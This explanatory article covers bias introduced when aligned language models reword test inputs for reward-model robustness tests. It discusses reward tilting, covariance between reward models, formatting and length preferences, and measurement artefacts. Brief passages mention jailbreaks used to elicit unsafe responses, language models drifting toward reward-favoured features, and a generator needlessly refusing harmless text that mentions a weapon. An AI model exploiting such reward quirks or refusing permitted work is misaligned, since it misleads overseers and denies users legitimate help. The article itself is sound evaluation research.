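# Bias from using an aligned language model to rewrite reward-model test inputs

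## What it means to test a reward model with rewritten inputs

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to track human preference. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among candidate answers, so an error in the scores can lead to a lasting pattern in the finished product's behavior. One way to look for such errors is to reword a test item without changing its meaning and check whether the scores change. Testers commonly use another language model to do the rewording, and that model's own tendencies can raise or lower the score.

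### What developers use the scores for

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the classic three-step recipe for aligning a language model. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The result is an aligned model, which is a language model trained after pretraining (the long first phase of training on a huge body of text) to give responses that people or a reward model prefer.

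Developers now use other signals alongside reward models. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, some developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model uses to grade answers, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. According to Lambert, training on preferences deals largely with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. Developers therefore rely on reward models to judge qualities such as tone and phrasing, which a rewrite is likely to change.

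The scores are also useful without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to one prompt and the user sees only the answer with the highest reward. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried this with 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2*. They generated 16 candidate answers to each question from a group of standard tests and counted each reward model's top-ranked candidate as its answer.

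### From two scores to a preference

To build a reward model, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, removes the part that predicts the next word, and adds a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The training data consist of labelled pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ (the better one) and a rejected response y⁻ (the worse one). The usual way to connect the two rewards to the human label is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

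P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference inside the brackets, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, is the margin. The sigmoid function σ turns the margin into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 1 gives about 0.73, a margin of 2 about 0.88, and a margin of −1 about 0.27. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which in practice means increasing the margins.

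*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would not change any probability. A tester therefore can't interpret a reward of 3.2 on its own and has to compare it with another reward from the same model.

The standard measure of quality is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher:

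ranking accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / (number of pairs)

Random guessing scores 50% when a reward model chooses between two responses. Malik and colleagues set one correct response against three wrong ones in most of their benchmark, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Across their 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-N sampling. It predicted much less about reinforcement learning, where reward models with quite different scores produced similarly good language models. Some high scorers did badly when they had been trained from a model other than the language model they were helping to train, even if it was only a differently tuned version of the same base model.

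Accuracy also discards information because it records only the sign of the margin. If a rewrite shrinks a margin from 2 to 0.2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.55, but the pair still counts as correct. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each pair's probability before and after a change and tests whether the average drop is larger than chance would explain.

### Why testers rewrite

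A reward model should give about the same score to two texts that mean the same thing. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) write this requirement in *reWordBench* as r(x, y) ≈ r(x̃, ỹ), where r is the score, x is the prompt, y is the response, and a tilde marks the reworded version.

Reward models can fail this requirement because human judgements are expensive, so training sets are small and contain accidental regularities. If annotators happened to prefer the longer response in most pairs, a reward model can learn to reward length. A language model trained with it will then drift towards longer answers that gain reward without being any better. An ordinary test set may well miss the fault because it comes from the same kind of data and has the same regularity. Rewriting the test inputs can reveal the fault by changing the accidental feature while keeping the meaning.

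Wu and colleagues made their benchmark by altering an existing set of labelled pairs.

| | Original | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. |
| Chosen response | Dolphin and shark. | Shark and dolphin. |
| Rejected response | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. | The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins. |

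The prompt asks for two species. The chosen response gives two and the rejected response gives three. The paraphrase keeps that difference, so a sound reward model should still score the chosen response higher. But the paraphrase only swaps the nouns in the chosen response, while it expands the rejected one from eight words to fourteen and makes it a fuller, more inviting sentence. If a reward model reversed its ranking here, a tester could not immediately tell whether the new wording had exposed a weakness or the fuller sentence had earned extra reward.

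Exact equivalence is hard to achieve even with cruder changes. Putting quotation marks around a response doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could reasonably consider it worse style and score it lower. Wu and colleagues therefore look mainly at rankings. Adding the same quotation marks to both responses should lower their scores by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

Zang and colleagues offer some evidence that failures in such tests matter when the reward model is later used for training. They trained two language models with each of ten reward models, one under clean conditions and one with noisy prompts and stylistically altered responses. The more a reward model's confidence had degraded in their tests, the worse the second language model did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The sample is small, and they had picked five reward models with low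 measured risk and five with high, which tends to inflate a correlation.

In other tests, the tester expects the score to change and measures by how much. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a reward depends on an attribute such as sentiment or helpfulness. Reber and colleagues argue that comparing the positive and negative responses already in a dataset could also measure the effect of other differences, such as more typos in the negative ones. They instead rewrite each response to flip the attribute and compare the rewards. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rewrites to check a guess about what a reward model favours. It adds the suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring response of a pair, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Comparing a text before and after such a rewrite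 isolates the attribute only if nothing else changed. Reber and colleagues found that other things often do change, so their method rewrites each text a second time to correct for this.

### Which texts change

A test item contains a prompt and two responses, and a tester can rewrite any of them.

Some tests rewrite only the prompt and leave the responses unchanged. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for one of four differently styled responses, then had language models paraphrase every prompt twice. A reward model counted as consistent on an item only if it ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of the prompt. The change can also be mechanical, as when Wu and colleagues encode the prompt with a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places and leave the responses in plain English.

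Other studies rewrite only one response in a pair and compare it with the other, unchanged response. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) count it as a failure when an altered version of the better response scores below the original worse one, or when an altered version of the worse response scores above the original better one. Work by He and colleagues uses the same setup to repair a reward model. They keep the better response, rewrite the worse one to show a superficial feature the reward model is suspected of favouring, and retrain on the new pairs. In this design, any other changes the generator makes to the text affect only one of the two scores being compared.

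A tester can also keep the prompt and rewrite both responses. Wu and colleagues shorten variable names and strip spaces from the Python code in both answers, which makes the code harder to read without changing what it computes. Zang and colleagues treat changes to prompts and changes to responses separately because users make typos and paste in stray links. Well-tuned language models seldom do, but their responses vary a great deal in length, format and wording. Among the 26 reward models they audited on chat data, changes to responses caused larger and more frequent losses of confidence than changes to prompts.

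The ocean-animals paraphrase is an example of the remaining design, in which the tester rewrites the prompt and both responses before the reward model scores them.

### Programs and language models as rewriters

The generator is the model or program that rewrites the test inputs, and a rewrite is the changed version it produces. The simplest generators are fixed templates and short scripts that put spaces around punctuation, append a random username, or swap neighbouring letters. A tester knows exactly what such a script changed because it makes only the edits it was written to make.

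Early work that combined altered prompts with reward-model scores used generators of this kind. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced TREvaL, a method that damages 1,000 open questions from a public dataset by misspelling words, swapping nearby words or substituting synonyms in 10%, 20% or 33% of the sentence. Language models answered the clean and the damaged questions, and a fixed reward model scored the answers. For Beaver-7B, a small model trained with human feedback, the average score fell from 43.2 to 28.4 under the heaviest misspelling, but only to 40.3 under the heaviest synonym substitution.

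TREvaL used a reward model to test the answering model, the reverse of the tests described above. Wang and colleagues scored each answer together with the prompt that produced it, including any misspellings. Part of the drop in score may therefore come from the reward model reacting to a garbled prompt rather than from worse answers, and the drop alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

Scripts are limited in what they can change. No template can turn a hostile film review into a friendly one, or restate a paragraph in natural English. A capable aligned model can do both from one sentence of instruction. Reber and colleagues give as an example "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." The output is fluent, the same model can handle any attribute that the tester can describe, and thousands of rewrites cost far less than human writers would. (They are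 not free: Pathmanathan and Huang count it in favour of their own search method that it needs no expensive calls to a larger model such as GPT-4.)

Researchers also use language models to rewrite test inputs in studies that aren't about reward models. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded all 285 test prompts. Two other language models then checked the rewrites for equivalence, and 262 remained.

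### Generator bias

A capable aligned model may improve a text while rewriting it. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. A rewrite may also make the tone politer or the layout tidier without being asked. If the reward model scores correctly spelled text higher, a rewrite meant to change only sentiment gains reward for its spelling, and the tester may attribute the gain to sentiment. An unrequested change may also affect the score without improving the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that high-quality reward models have biases towards the styles of particular language models. They did not test rewriting, but their finding makes it plausible that a text can gain or lose reward merely by taking on the style of the model that rewrote it.

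Generator bias is the average change in reward that comes from the generator's own habits and not from the change it was asked to make. For a single text, Reber and colleagues define the underlying error as

error = r(x, actual rewrite) − r(x, ideal rewrite)

where the ideal rewrite differs from the original in the requested attribute and in nothing else. Averaging this error over many texts gives the generator bias. Nobody has the ideal rewrites, since a tester who had them would not need the generator, so nobody can compute the error directly.

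*VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, allows for rewrites that pass every check and still change more than their instruction asked. It treats these extra changes as an error term, and its method stays reliable as long as the signal from the intended change dominates the combined errors. A sentiment test can meet that condition if sentiment has a large effect on the reward. A paraphrase test is less reliable because the intended change in reward is zero, so even a small generator bias can look like a finding.

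## Why an aligned model's rewrites tend to score higher

When an aligned model generates the rewrites, its reward training may influence the test, even if it was trained with a different reward model from the one being tested. A short derivation shows when this can happen. The size of the effect depends on which unrequested changes the generator makes and how the tested reward model scores each one.

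### How reward training shifts what a model writes

A language model trained on a reward without restraint tends to end up producing odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and penalise the new model for drifting away from it. For each prompt x they look for the distribution p over responses y that maximises

E_p[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

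Here E_p means the average over responses drawn from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over p of log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

−β · E_p[ log( p(y|x) / ( p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

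The lower part of the fraction is almost a probability distribution, except that its values add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) fixes that. If p* is the result, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*), and only the KL term depends on p. The objective is highest when that term is zero, so the optimum is

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal aligned model can still write everything the reference model could, but each response becomes more or less likely according to its reward. Researchers call this tilting.

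Suppose a model has three equally likely paraphrases of a sentence, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, so the mean reward is 1. With β = 1, tilting multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which raise the mean reward to about 1.58 even though the instruction ("paraphrase this") is the same.

### The two reward models have to agree

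That gain is in the reward used for training. The tester cares about a second reward model, r′, and tilting towards r raises r′ only if the two tend to go up together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an exact version for any bounded property of a response (they write β for what is 1/β here). With r′ as the property, it reads

E_p*[ r′ ] − E_ref[ r′ ] = Cov_ref( r′, exp(r/β) ) / Z

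where Cov_ref is the covariance over responses from the reference model. When 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the rise in r′ is about

Cov_ref( r, r′ ) / β

In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) derive the same exact identity while studying how to steer a model towards a reward that nobody can query directly.

If r′ is the very reward used in training, the covariance is a variance and can't be negative. Otherwise anything can happen, as two made-up reward models show on the three paraphrases:

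| Paraphrase | Probability before | Probability after | Training reward r | r′ that partly agrees | r′ that disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean before | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean after | | | 1.58 | 1.15 | 0.42 |

The covariances with r are 0.67, 0.33 and −0.67. They match the sign of every change but overstate its size, because the tilt at β = 1 is too strong for the approximation to be accurate. At β = 10, r rises by 0.067, equal to the approximation. Under strong tilting, even the sign can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare responses with extremely high reward can dominate the exponential weight and reverse the direction that the average rewards suggest.

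Two reward models trained to track human preference probably agree to some extent, but a tester shouldn't assume they do. Sargood and colleagues treat available reward models as imperfect proxies for a true reward and show that one candidate can score higher than another on every proxy but lower on the true reward.

### Where the idealisation fails

Real training does not reach p*. Shapira and colleagues describe the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as approximating it when run near convergence with a flexible enough model. Results from image generation show how far training can end up from p*. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned generators that draw a picture in one to four steps. With one step, the target rewards hardly improved. With four, one method raised them, but a separate learned score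 of how well the picture fits its text, which plays the part of r′, dropped substantially. Language models may behave differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that a model trained on one reward will score well on every similar reward.

The derivation also assumes a single prompt, but rewriting involves two. The generator is given a prompt like "rewrite this review", and its training rewarded good answers to such requests. The tested reward model then scores the output as an answer to the original prompt. The relevant covariance is therefore between the generator's reward for the output as a rewrite and the tested model's reward for it as a response to the original prompt. Nobody seems to have measured it. Fixing a typo probably raises both rewards, while adding a friendly opening such as "Certainly, here is your revised text" may raise only the first. The link between the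 two rewards is weaker still when the tester rewrites the prompt and leaves the response alone, because the generator's training didn't reward how well someone else's answer fits the new wording.

A rewriting instruction also limits the gain. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so tilting can gain little if the instruction leaves only near-identical outputs. For a feature that is either present or absent, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in its frequency is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is how often the reference model produces it. For example, if a bulleted list adds exactly 1 to the training reward and β = 1, tilting raises the share of rewrites with lists from 50% to 73%. If the instruction has already cut the reference model's share to 1%, tilting raises it to only 2.7%.

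The formulas compare an aligned model's rewrites with those of its reference model, but a test compares them with the original text, so the gain in reward also depends on how good that text already is. A hastily typed human review leaves a lot of room for improvement, while a polished answer from another aligned model may leave almost none, and rewriting it could even lower its reward.

### What models change when they edit

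Based on the argument so far, rewriting should raise scores only if the generator makes particular changes and the reward model scores those changes higher. Most studies look at only one of these two conditions.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays edited by people with the same essays edited by language models. People made small revisions that went in many directions. The language models made much larger changes to both style and argument, and all moved the essays in the same direction. The model-edited essays ended up in a region of embedding space (a numerical map of meaning) that held no earlier human essay. The comparison involves no reward scores, but it suggests that generators share these habits, in which case averaging over several generators would not remove them.

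**Corrected errors.** This explanation has the most direct evidence. In Reber and colleagues' typo experiment, GPT-4o corrected errors it wasn't asked to correct, and those corrections raised the texts' reward.

A generator that corrects misspellings may also change dialect to standard English, and the evidence on whether this raises reward is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language, and that in some cases a reward model reversed its choice between two responses once they were in that dialect. A generator that standardizes dialect without being asked could therefore score higher. But *The Dialect Tax* (2026) scored isolated words and word fragments that occur only in dialect text or only in standard text, and reward models generally scored the dialect ones higher. Both results can be right, because scoring isolated fragments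 is very different from scoring sentences. Together they don't establish the direction of the effect for any particular reward model, and neither paper examines what a generator does to dialect when asked for some other change.

**Tidier formatting.** Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, a paper at the ACL conference, took model-written responses that contained a formatting pattern, removed the pattern, and asked which version each reward model scored higher. They used 200 pairs per pattern. A reward model indifferent to the pattern should prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time. For three of the models they tested, the percentages were:

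| Reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

Bold text raises scores from all three reward models with almost no downside, and lists raise scores from two of them. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases, yet its preference for lists is stronger than FsfairX's.

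Such a preference takes little data to create. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a reward model's training pairs, and the trained model preferred the list version 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised that to 77.5%.

They also tested how the preference affects language models during training, where tilting can be observed. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold and lists. They trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the best and worst of a model's own answers as ranked by a reward model. The model then used more bold and more lists with all four reward models they tried, including the one trained on the cleaned data. In a second experiment, they started from a version of Llama that used less of this formatting. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO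 increased its use more than a single round of DPO did.

These models were answering questions, not rewriting text. A generator told to paraphrase a plain paragraph may or may not add bold text, depending on the instruction, and a tester can check for this with a simple script. Human raters in Zhang and colleagues' data also tended to prefer responses with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. A tidier rewrite may therefore deserve part of its higher score, but the extra reward still counts as generator bias.

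**Added detail.** In the ocean-animals paraphrase, the generator lengthened a response without being asked. The reward for length alone seems modest, though, despite longer answers' reputation for winning. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of a response at a time, using Reber and colleagues' double rewriting to cancel its other edits. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges with those of human raters. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in only 60.1%. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias in reward models comes from measuring it on ordinary datasets without rewriting.

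Jargon and vagueness are more of a worry, because on both the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the cases. Across the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A generator that restates a plain sentence in technical terms could therefore gain reward for text that people like less. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for these changes, so their figures measure how reward models score them, not how often a generator makes them unprompted.

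Safety tests need harmful responses, and an aligned model asked to rewrite one may refuse or tone it down. Malik and colleagues had a related problem when they built the safety part of their benchmark. Each item pairs a harmful request, such as one for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, with one response that refuses and three that comply. Recent language models refused so consistently that the researchers had to add deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to get enough compliant responses.

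Reward models favour the refusal just as consistently. The leading entries on the benchmark, which include some language-model judges, picked it in 88% to 97% of items, against 25% for guessing. A compliant response therefore probably gains a good deal of reward if the generator turns it into a warning or a refusal, although Malik and colleagues did not test rewriting. This gain depends on the prompt being harmful. If the generator refuses to rewrite a harmless text because it mentions a weapon, the refusal is a bad answer to a harmless question and should score lower.

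### Shared data and shared base models

The covariance between two rewards should be larger when they come from the same preferences. One of the training sets that Malik and colleagues used contains about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on them learns GPT-4o's preferences, so if a tester then uses GPT-4o as the generator, the generator and the reward model should have similar preferences. This is an inference from how the data was produced, but Malik and colleagues found an effect of that kind. They had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models trained on this data, which also includes answers from the Tulu family of models, ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on other data did.

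They found a separate effect of the base model, the language model from which a developer builds the reward model. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked answers from their own family higher than the other reward models did. Comparing rankings of identical answers controls for some families writing better than others. The difference was statistically significant but small.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation, which is that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers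 then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In their experiments, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two.

To trace the source, they solved the tilting formula for the reward. This gives r(x, y) = β · log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so any two language models define an implicit reward that would turn one into the other. For the step from Gemma to Llama, the word with the highest implicit reward was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from formatting marks, was "Love". So a reward model tends to give high scores to the words its base model is likely to write.

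If this carries over from single words to whole paragraphs, a generator from the same family as the reward model has an advantage even before alignment. The bias would then be in p_ref itself, so replacing the aligned model with its untuned base would not remove it. Avoiding a shared base can be difficult because reward models are built on few model families. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that in December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the most widely used leaderboard, were built on Llama 3 models.

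### When the reward falls instead

A rewrite's total change in reward is the effect of the requested change plus the generator bias. A rewrite meant to make a text worse can therefore lower the score overall even though the generator's habits raise it. If inserted errors lower the score by 1 point and unrequested tidying raises it by 0.3, the tester measures a drop of only 0.7 and underestimates how strongly the reward model reacts to errors.

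In the factuality test by Malik and colleagues, some wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle mistakes, and others from models that had made mistakes naturally. The test was hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers were natural ones, and the planted errors were easier to detect despite the fluent prose. Results for padding were closer to chance, with the wordier version winning 60.1% of the time.

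The generator bias can be negative when the generator often adds something that the tested reward model scores low. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Gemma models put more emojis in their answers than Llama or Mistral models, and FsfairX scored the version with emojis higher in only 15% of pairs. A tester who used Gemma to paraphrase responses for FsfairX without forbidding emojis might well find that paraphrasing lowers the reward.

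## How the bias changes a test result

A reward gain that comes from the generator can make a reward model look more or less robust than it is, depending on which response receives the gain. Most of this follows from arithmetic on the margin, and published experiments address only parts of it.

### The margin after a rewrite

Let m be the margin of a pair before the test. Suppose rewriting changes the reward of the chosen response by u_w and the reward of the rejected response by u_l (w for winner, l for loser). The new margin is

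m′ = ( r(chosen) + u_w ) − ( r(rejected) + u_l ) = m + u_w − u_l

If the tester changes neither a response nor its prompt, that response's u is zero. Zang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry probability σ(m) to measure the reward model's confidence that the chosen response is better. For example, m = 1 gives a confidence of 0.73. If the requested change has no effect on the reward, an unbiased test would give 0.73 again.

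| What the tester rewrites | New margin | Example gains | New confidence | Error if rewrites gain reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen response only | m + u_w | u_w = 0.8 | 0.86 | Hides fragility |
| Rejected response only | m − u_l | u_l = 0.8 | 0.55 | Exaggerates fragility |
| Both responses | m + u_w − u_l | u_w = 0.3, u_l = 0.8 | 0.62 | Exaggerates if the rejected response gains more, hides if the chosen one does |
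| Prompt only | m + u_w − u_l | u_w = 0.5, u_l = −0.1 | 0.83 | Either, depending on which response the new wording favours |

The gains are made up, but 0.8 is a plausible figure. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label features of texts in a large preference dataset, then estimated how much each feature added to an open-source reward model's score. Texts labelled eloquent scored 0.81 points higher than texts without that label, other features being equal, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. The study compared existing texts, so it only suggests how much a rewrite might gain by making a plain text eloquent.

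In the first two rows, the error reverses direction if rewriting lowers the reward. A lower reward can be justified, because rewriting can introduce mistakes. Zang and colleagues print a response before and after lengthening. The original correctly gives the 23rd of a month starting on a Monday as a Tuesday, but the longer version gives Wednesday. If the chosen response picks up an error like this, the reward model should score it lower, but a tester who assumes the meaning is unchanged will count the drop as fragility.

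### Rewriting one response

Suppose a reward model is fragile and lowers a good response's score by 0.8 only because the wording is unfamiliar. If the generator also tidies the response, and the tidying raises the score by 0.8, the two effects cancel. Confidence stays at 0.73 and the reward model passes the test. This error can occur in any test that alters only the chosen response, including the robustness measure that Pathmanathan and Huang use.

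Rewriting only the rejected response biases the result in the opposite direction. A reward model that doesn't react to rewording can still drop to 0.55 because the rejected response is now tidier. A gain above 1 reverses the ranking.

Many testers look specifically for reversals. A correctly ranked pair reverses if the chosen response's score falls, or the rejected response's score rises, by more than the original margin m. An upward generator bias makes such a fall less likely and such a rise more likely, so failures should appear mainly in rewrites of rejected responses.

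Pathmanathan and Huang report a pattern of this kind from a comparison of their own search method with two simpler ones, random perturbation and prompting a language model to vary named attributes. They used 512 test pairs from each of two safety datasets. The simpler methods found rejected responses that the reward model scored too high, but not chosen responses that it scored too low. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the simpler methods searching without using the reward model. Generator bias could also contribute, but they did not measure it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

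He and colleagues add a suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the other. Editing in both directions can cancel the bias. If the behaviour is worth 0.5 and the generator's rewriting adds another 0.3 each time, adding the behaviour raises the reward by 0.8, while removing it lowers the reward by only 0.2. The average of the two is the correct 0.5, but only because the gain from rewriting was the same both times. The gains may differ here, since the lower-scoring response probably has more room for improvement. He and colleagues tell their generator to preserve a text's errors, length and style as closely as possible, which should shrink both gains to the extent that it complies.

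### Rewriting both responses

Rewriting both responses cancels the bias only if it raises both scores by the same amount. If both gain 0.8, the margin is still 1 and the confidence is still 0.73. Equal gains are not guaranteed, however, and the two gains will probably differ.

Suppose every corrected typo adds 0.1 to the reward. The chosen response has three typos, the rejected response has eight, and the generator corrects them all. The gains are 0.3 and 0.8, as in the third row of the table. Correcting both responses in the same way therefore shrinks the margin by 0.5, the part that came from the rejected response's five extra typos. The same applies to eloquence and list formatting, which a response can't gain if it already has them. So a generator that rewrites every text towards one style tends to remove the part of the margin that came from style.

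Part of the drop in the reward model's confidence may be legitimate. If annotators preferred the chosen response partly because it was better written, the two responses are closer in quality after rewriting, and a reward model that tracks human preference should give them a smaller margin than the original pair.

The better response in a pair is sometimes the less polished one. If the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is polished, the correct answer may gain more from rewriting, and rewriting both would then hide the reward model's fragility.

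Rewriting can change a test result when it alters the two texts in a pair unevenly, as in a study by Revel and colleagues. They had Mistral 7B Instruct, a small aligned model, reword both texts in about 1,600 pairs. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the same meaning, intent and intensity. The reward model agreed with the human labels 74% of the time on the full dataset and 71% on the rewritten texts. The odds that it went from right to wrong on a pair were 1.13 times higher when the chosen text had become less positive in tone, and 1.12 times higher when the rejected text had become more positive. The researchers found no significant effect for the other features they checked, such as eloquence and coherence.

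These effects are small, and the labels behind them are unreliable. When Revel and colleagues had two other language models label a sample of the original texts, the models' labels for sentiment and eloquence sometimes did not correlate with GPT-4 Turbo's. The direction of the effects still fits the formula, in which the effect of a change in tone depends on which side it falls on. The rewrites also stayed close to the originals on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so that kind of check would not have caught the problem.

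The sign of the result can depend on the starting texts. Zang and colleagues expanded the responses in the chat sections of two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench. They report the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, this figure was −0.38 on RM-Bench, where confidence rose, and +0.42 on RewardBench, where it fell. They requested the extra length, so the numbers don't isolate generator bias, but they show that one kind of rewrite can help the chosen responses in one dataset and the rejected responses in another.

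### Rewriting only the prompt

When the tester rewrites only the prompt, both responses' rewards can still change, but any change common to both cancels out in the margin. For example, a politer prompt could raise both rewards by 2 points and leave the confidence unchanged.

The margin changes if the new wording suits one response better than the other. Suppose the generator sharpened the ocean-animals prompt to "Name exactly two". The rejected response, which names three, would break an explicit instruction, and the margin should grow. The reward model would then look more reliable than it is on the wording that users type. If the generator loosened the request to "Name some animals that live in the ocean", the rejected response would be a good answer and the human label would no longer apply.

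Scripted changes to the prompt alone can greatly alter how a reward model ranks responses. Wu and colleagues applied a 13-place letter cipher to prompts, which cut the accuracy of one reward model, GRM-Llama3-8B, from 92% to 28%. A less familiar cipher, with a shift of two, cut it to 19%. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model systematically scored the wrong response higher. A plausible reason is that the correct response to some items is a refusal, which the model will score higher only if it detects that the request is harmful.

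Much smaller edits also have an effect. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, appending a random username to chat prompts lowered the OffsetBias reward model's confidence by about half a standard deviation of the change. The audit's scripts made prompts harder to read or added clutter. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of an aligned model making users' prompts clearer.

### What each measure can miss

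Ranking accuracy counts only whether the reward model scores the better answer higher, so an upward shift in the margin raises accuracy only when it corrects a pair the model had ranked wrongly. The rise can still be large. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" after each line of both answers to Python problems, the accuracy of one reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 70% to 91%. If a tester averages results over many kinds of change, a rise like this can cancel real drops elsewhere.

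Of the usual measures, only the change in raw reward shows a gain common to both responses. Reporting it separately for chosen and rejected responses gives u_w and u_l directly. Reber and colleagues compare reward distributions before and after rewriting because unrequested changes can show up as a shift. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations hardly affect accuracy but change the rewards drastically.

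However, raw rewards are hard to compare between reward models because each model has its own scale. Wu and colleagues used the sigmoid function to map all rewards to between 0 and 1, but the size of a change then depends on an arbitrary offset. A rise from −0.5 to 0.5 becomes a rise from 0.38 to 0.62. If another reward model has identical preferences but adds 5 to every reward, the same rise becomes 0.989 to 0.996 and looks negligible.

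The change in confidence avoids that problem because it uses the margin, and it responds to shifts in both directions, though not equally. Starting from a margin of 1, a gain of 0.8 adds 0.13 to the confidence, while a loss of 0.8 removes 0.18. If the margin rises by 0.8 in half the pairs and falls by 0.8 in the other half, the average margin is unchanged, but the average confidence drops from 0.73 to 0.70. Uneven rewriting can therefore look like a loss of confidence even when the generator favours neither side on average. Accuracy has a similar weakness, because when most pairs start out correctly ranked, random changes can usually break more rankings than they can fix.

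Accuracy and confidence can also give different results on the same test. Across 26 reward models, Zang and colleagues found correlations between the two ranging from −0.50 to 0.67, depending on the kind of change and the subject of the prompts. In their small training experiment, the loss of confidence correlated significantly with how well the language models did, but the change in accuracy did not, which is some reason to prefer confidence as the measure.

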